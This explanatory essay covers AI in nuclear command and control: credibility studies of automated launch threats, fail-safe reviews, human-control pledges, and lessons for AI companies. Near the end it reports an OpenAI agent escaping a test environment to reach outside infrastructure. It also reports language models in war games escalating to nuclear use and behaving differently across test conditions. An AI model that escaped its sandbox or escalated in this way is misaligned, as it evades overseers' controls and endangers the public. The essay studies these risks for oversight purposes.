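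A government might still want automation to make its nuclear threats more believable. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two American political scientists, start from the problem that carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would be suicidal, so the other side may not believe it. A computer would not take the consequences into account unless someone programmed it to. Handing it the decision makes it harder for the government to back down, just as a driver in a game of chicken can no longer swerve after throwing the steering wheel out of the car.

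Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated nuclear threats on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. Respondents read different versions of the threat, some backed by an automated launch system. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz report that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. They were more cautious in their 2025 paper, where they called the evidence for an advantage over ordinary nuclear threats "somewhat inconsistent". Automated threats also made the public more supportive of military spending than vague threats did.

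A survey cannot show how a cabinet would behave in a real crisis. Russia would also first have to convince other governments that it had given up control and could not secretly switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz do not want any state to build such a system, but their result gives a reason to doubt that every government will follow Hruby and Miller's advice.

A fully autonomous nuclear delivery system could change course, avoid interceptors and choose a target without human help. No country had one in 2021, though Russia was developing a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile with some autonomy. Such weapons could make a state more confident that it could retaliate, which is stabilizing. But hackers might redirect them with false navigation signals, and an adversary that could not predict their behavior might assume the worst and escalate. Hruby and Miller propose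 a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood, perhaps with exceptions for limited autonomy.

For AI in general, they want the United States to fund research on testing and fail-safe design and to publish as much of that research as is safe. They also want nuclear-armed states to declare limits on their use of AI and to discuss the dangers with one another, perhaps beginning with shared technical standards for testing.

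### What has changed since 2021

Hruby and Miller's paper is most dated in its description of the technology. They wrote that experts widely expected general-purpose AI to be a decade or two from maturity, and they did not discuss large language models. Four years later, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, described flexible systems that could plan, reason and carry out complex work on their own. Hruby and Miller's remark that China had no public policy on human control of nuclear weapons is also out of date, because Xi Jinping endorsed such control in a joint statement with President Biden in November 2024.

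American commanders have also become more open about their plans. In 2021 the Pentagon's AI center listed no nuclear work among its published priorities. By March 2025, US Strategic Command was telling Congress that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that humans would keep authority over decisions. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that Congress had already declared in the fiscal year 2025 defense act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards.

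There is less public evidence of actual use. Mishra and Reiner say that the software in missile warning systems is rule-based. They also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD program that merges data from more than 300 sensors, though their source for it dates from March 2021. Other uses they list include predicting equipment failures and recognizing mobile launchers in images. They often switch between what such tools do now and what they could do, but they class the AI in nuclear command so far as narrow, meaning that each program does one specific job. They give no example of a large language model being used there.

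Sarah Mineiro, who argued for greater reliance on AI at the CSIS debate, said that AI was already used in almost every part of NC3, including the analysis of missile warning data. She used a legal definition of AI that covers any machine-based system making predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This includes a lot of older software, so her claim is compatible with Mishra and Reiner's more modest account.

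Her best argument was that every minute a computer saves in working out a missile's path gives the president another minute to think. She also wanted to use AI for war games and planning. Scharre answered that leaders might spend the extra minutes wondering whether to believe the software. He gave the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received the false alarm of 1983. Petrov doubted it because a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles and because he knew the satellite system was new. Scharre didn't think a computer would have had that context.

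Mineiro and Scharre disagreed less than the format suggested. She opposed automated launch and had little interest in AI that writes plans for a nuclear response, while he accepted AI for routine tasks with plenty of data and a clear right answer. Missile warning is the most important of the unsettled cases between these. It looks like routine data sorting most of the time, but an attack or an unfamiliar fault would not be routine.

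### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model could draft the assessments and options that leaders read, even if it never makes a launch decision. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) at King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

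On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and, without seeing the opponent's choice, chose an action that could differ from that intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes short of all-out war, in 95 percent of the games. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 made less extreme choices but simulated accidents led to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

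The rules probably explain much of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. A threat of strategic attack had its full effect only after someone had crossed the tactical threshold. The players in one scenario were told that success required decisive nuclear action. The 95 percent figure may be too high, because it seems to include every action above the threshold, and two of those are only threats. Payne had no human players for comparison, and he acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

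The change in GPT-5.2 is more informative because it suggests that a model can look restrained in one test and behave aggressively in another. But the deadline may not be the whole cause of the change, since the games with deadlines also used different stories from the games without them.

Another test gave very different numbers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios, choosing from a fixed list of answers. The researchers varied the country and the wording, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

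GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference in results. A single question with no opponent and no score gives a model much less reason to escalate than Payne's game does. Neither setup closely resembles a presidential briefing, and the studies don't show whether human experts would have done better.

For decision support, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is at least as worrying as the threats. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers and used a setting that allows variation, so their method accounts for some of the inconsistency. Still, a leader who saw only one run could not tell that the next might recommend the opposite.

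### AI for catching violators

Rohlfing has been more hopeful about AI outside the launch system. She thinks machine learning could help detect illicit weapons work and verify that states are keeping their agreements, including the ban on nuclear weapons that she proposes. Hruby and Miller agree that the potential is large. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies tested the idea on public trade records and found that AI could expose previously unknown companies that might be involved in nuclear smuggling. Governments can publish such evidence without revealing their intelligence sources.

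False alarms are a problem here too. Few companies trade in nuclear technology illegally, so many of those the software flags will be innocent. But investigators can take weeks to check a suspicious shipment, while a president may have only minutes to check a missile warning.

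## Keeping humans in control of launch, and reviewing the systems that inform them

Most proposals for governing AI in nuclear forces begin by reserving the launch decision for a person. Several governments have promised this, but none has explained how it would work once software produces much of what the president knows. NTI's main answer is for each nuclear-armed state to have independent experts review the whole system.

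### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That year, in a joint paper for the United Nations, Britain, France and the United States similarly promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the joint paper never mentions AI.

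In a joint statement in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. Their statement is narrower than the Western pledge, which also covers the actions that inform the decision. If a leader ordered a launch because of a fully automated warning, the order would satisfy the statement with China but arguably break the Western pledge.

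Nobody can enforce any of these political statements, and Russia joined neither of the joint ones. The State Department once hoped for wider agreement, and its draft declaration on military AI listed human control of nuclear decisions as a best practice, in nearly the words of the Western pledge. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether the current or future administrations would follow through on the agreement with Xi. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy that treats military adoption of AI as a race, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a February meeting of more than 60 specialists.

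China also says it will never use nuclear weapons first, which would remove much of the pressure for a quick decision. In *Nuclear Fail-Safe* (2024), Zhu Junwei of the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, says claims that China has moved toward launching on warning are unsubstantiated, but concedes that the public has limited information on the subject.

In 2021, Hruby and Miller had called on nuclear-armed states to declare limits on their use of AI. The pledges partly meet that request, but there is no sign that NTI caused them, and the three Western governments described theirs as long-standing policy.

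### Why a human decision may not be enough

In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), senior director Isabelle Williams calls questions of human control important but "insufficient". She argues that AI is also moving into intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber operations and decision support, where it can affect how leaders interpret a warning or an enemy's intentions. A president who depends on AI-generated assessments could make the final decision without any independent basis for it.

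It is hard to establish how far AI has already entered NC3. Williams says AI is beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise, and the specialists at the February meeting assumed that some of NC3 already uses it. A few months earlier, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony he quotes, in which Strategic Command promised to use AI to speed up decisions. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI.

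Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it conflicts with one's own evidence or expertise. Shanahan expects it to be especially dangerous in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress. Suppose again that only 9 percent of a warning sensor's alarms are real. If an officer recognizes 99 out of 100 false alarms and never dismisses a real one, 91 percent of the alarms that get past the officer are real. If the officer usually goes along with the machine and recognizes only 1 false alarm in 10, just 10 percent of them are real, so having a human in the loop adds almost nothing.

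The opposite problem is the trust gap, in which people ignore a machine even when it is right. An officer who dismissed every alarm would never pass on a false one, but would also miss a real attack. Making officers more suspicious is therefore not enough, because they need a way to tell good output from bad, and that is difficult when they cannot see how the software reached its answer.

Human control also requires time. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets a reasonable minimum: leaders must know when AI has generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A president with three to seven minutes to decide could hardly do all that. One panelist at the Federation of American Scientists meeting argued that slowness can be useful, because diplomacy through human channels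 restrains both sides.

In some cases a leader would not even know there was anything to challenge. Shanahan's examples are Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses computer vision, and language models that help staff define a problem. Neither is part of nuclear command, but their results can feed into one assessment after another until they affect the options a president sees. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This rule would be useful and take little effort, but it would miss uses that nobody recorded. Shanahan warns that AI output from non-nuclear work can reach nuclear planners without attribution.

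Rohlfing's objection to relying on a human decision applies even without AI. As she sees it, deterrence is already flawed because one leader can usually order a launch alone, and a human-in-the-loop rule leaves that leader in charge. The rule would usefully prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but it would not restrain a reckless president.

*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) includes guardrails around the president's sole authority to order a launch among the safeguards the United States could consider. Steven Andreasen is a former National Security Council official who advises NTI. A guardrail that required a second official's consent would protect against one person's bad judgment, but it would do less about bad information, because both officials would probably be relying on the same assessments.

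### The first fail-safe review and its successor

NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct comprehensive, independent and periodic fail-safe reviews. Existing fail-safe measures include coded locks and the two-person rule, under which no individual can in practice launch or detonate a weapon. In the United States, that rule applies to the people who carry out a launch order, but the president can give the order alone.

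The first American review ran from 1990 to 1992. Sam Nunn, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had urged the government to conduct one, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead it. Her committee examined whether the command system could carry out an authorized order quickly and reliably while also preventing an unauthorized launch. These requirements conflict because a lock that stops a rogue crew could also stop a crew with a valid order if the code fails to arrive.

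The committee drew on three working groups and five study groups. It protected its independence by hearing from experts outside government, using red teams and considering dissenting views, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

Andreasen credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use. Most of its findings are still classified, so outsiders can check very little of this. NTI's summary finds compelling evidence that the Pentagon followed the advice to put coded locks on its missile submarines, and secondary sources suggest that it finished installing them in 1996 or 1997. The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch, but little is publicly known about what the Pentagon did with that idea. NTI's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review* says without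 qualification that the government later implemented the opportunities the committee had identified, but NTI's own summary cannot fully document that claim.

Nunn proposed new reviews in March 2020, this time for all nuclear-armed states. Congress ordered an American review the following year. It was supposed to resemble Kirkpatrick's and to cover the weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, but it gives no findings. No public version seems to exist, not even a redacted one like that of the 1992 report.

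*Chapter 24* of the U.S. Code already requires officials to assess nuclear delivery and command systems every even-numbered year for safety, security, performance and military effectiveness. A fail-safe review differs mainly in that outsiders take part and concentrate on how the weapons could be used unintentionally.

### What a review of AI would examine

Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions that earlier reviews may have relied on, namely that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before anyone depends on it.

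Suppose the military has a program for sorting satellite images and wants to use its results in missile warning. Reviewers would first trace where those results go, including through conventional networks that share data with NC3. They would then try to corrupt the program's data and measure how often it raised false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the software together with the people who use it, under realistic conditions, since a model that does well by itself might make its users less careful. Following the European Leadership Network commentary, reviewers would also check who is responsible for each decision and whether a person can interrupt or override the software.

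The federation also wants barriers against function creep, which happens when a tool introduced for one job gradually takes on a more dangerous one. An agency that had approved a program for maintenance or image sorting would need a new review, tests and authorization before moving it into a more sensitive role. Pledges of human control do not prevent this, because a person can remain formally in charge each time the tool's role expands.

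The size of the system makes it hard to review. According to Shanahan, the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a huge number of other systems feed into them or could. He says that no current simulation can capture how all these systems would behave in a real crisis, and that war games are essential but not sufficient. Normal accident theory would predict that a review could find many individual faults and still miss the combination that causes an accident. AI systems also change too quickly for reviews to be 30 years apart, as the first two American reviews were.

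### Secrecy, independence and rivals

Much of any review has to remain secret because a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker. The public therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers were thorough or whether the government acted on their advice. NTI wants Congress to oversee the American review and its results. That is probably the best substitute for publication, but it depends on whether the few people with access to the secrets take an interest.

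Reviewers who are both independent and well informed are also hard to find. NTI asks for significant input from scientists and the private sector. At a meeting in Beijing in October 2024, former American and Asian officials and experts discussed the idea with current and former Chinese officials and experts. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records their suggestion that states could use retired nuclear scientists, military officials and civilian defense officials. They know the systems well, but some will have spent their careers designing or defending them, which may make them less independent.

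AI makes recruitment even harder because a review panel would need expertise in both AI and nuclear operations. Williams says people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Some of the panel's best-qualified AI specialists would also come from companies that hope to sell their models to the military.

The Beijing participants agreed that every nuclear-armed state could benefit from conducting its own review, without foreign inspectors or any duty to share the results. They had more trouble with the word "fail-safe", which does not translate easily into Chinese. One translation they discussed meant preventing a loss of control over nuclear weapons, and another meant managing the consequences of an accident. Zhu, whose institution hosted the meeting, later endorsed regular reviews and wrote that China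 might share its own views if it did not feel pressured by the United States.

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* lists workshops with nongovernmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, but none in Russia. Andreasen (2026) reports that in February 2026, 75 signatories from 21 countries asked the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to endorse fail-safe measures jointly at that spring's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These are encouraging signs of interest, but supporting a review is much easier for a retired official or a think tank than for a government, which would have to admit to itself that its weapons might not be safe and pay to fix them.

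Some safeguards are worthwhile whatever rivals do. A lock on an American missile helps prevent an unauthorized American launch even if Russia never reviews its own systems. Other safeguards carry military risks. An enemy who stole the code for destroying a missile in flight could use it to defeat a real retaliatory strike, and a president who takes longer to decide may lose some of the missiles in silos. A state could conduct a review alone but refuse to adopt the riskier safeguards unless its rivals did the same.

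### Treaties and smaller steps

More than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers, religious leaders and others met in Rome to adopt the Rome Declaration of July 16, 2026. It supports fail-safe reviews and longer decision times, but goes further than national reviews by calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons. Governments would probably disagree about whether almost any use short of automated launch was reckless.

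They would also struggle to verify such a treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to check a limit on AI they would have to examine some of a rival's most secret software, which the rival could change as soon as they left. Fail-safe reviews avoid this problem because no one has to verify them, but for the same reason they give a rival little reassurance.

The European Leadership Network commentary treats the treaty proposal as serious but predicts that negotiations will be slow. It recommends that, in the meantime, states regularly test their hotlines, exchange their principles for human control and notify each other of exercises that involve autonomous systems. It also recommends taking some nuclear forces off high alert, which would do the most to give leaders time.

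Shanahan also thinks a formal agreement against AI launch authority is unlikely soon. He proposes that leaders publicly commit to human control, order detailed studies of AI in every connected system, and ban particular uses if the studies show they are too dangerous. *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the Arms Control Association's magazine in November 2026, emphasizes cooperation more and argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Agreed procedures would be easier to rehearse than a one-sentence pledge, though each side would still have to trust the other's account of what its software does.

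### What carries over to AI companies

Parts of this approach could also apply to companies that develop advanced AI, although this comparison is not NTI's. Rohlfing advised planning for cyberattacks as if intruders might already be inside. The European Leadership Network commentary reaches a similar conclusion about AI after an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and gained access to outside infrastructure. It argues that assurances about a model's behavior are not enough, and that several layers of barriers should keep AI tools away from data and functions they are not authorized to use. It does not treat the incident as evidence that a language model could break into nuclear command.

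Outside audits are the closest parallel to fail-safe reviews. On September 29, 2026, technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls, board supervision and independent external audits. In a hostile opinion piece, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) objects that nobody can effectively enforce the accord. By contrast, Congress required the latest American fail-safe review by law. Reviewers in both fields still depend on the organization under review for access. Companies have a weaker case for secrecy, however, because much of what an auditor learns about their safety practices would not help anyone steal or misuse their models.

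AI companies could also declare some uses off limits. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought companies should rule out the use of their systems in nuclear launch authority. The companies would give up little by doing so, because American policy already reserves the launch decision for the president. Broader limits might meet more resistance from military customers, and the federation cites a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as an example of this tension. In an essay for the same report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace adds that the military vets the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, and that the same principle would suit people who operate AI in sensitive settings.

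The analogy between nuclear weapons and AI has limits. Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies build most of the advanced AI for commercial purposes. Panda notes that a nuclear bomb needs one of two particular isotopes, so inspectors can define how much material is significant and track it. Nobody can set an equally clear threshold for computing power, because data and training methods also determine how dangerous a model is. For these and other reasons, participants doubted that governments could copy the nuclear nonproliferation system for AI.

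They also described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. A model that passes a review for one job may therefore fail at another, and an update can change its behavior. Reviewers would have to test a model again whenever the developer changed it or a user gave it a new job. Reviews on a fixed schedule, like the two-year one for American nuclear systems, could lag far behind these changes.
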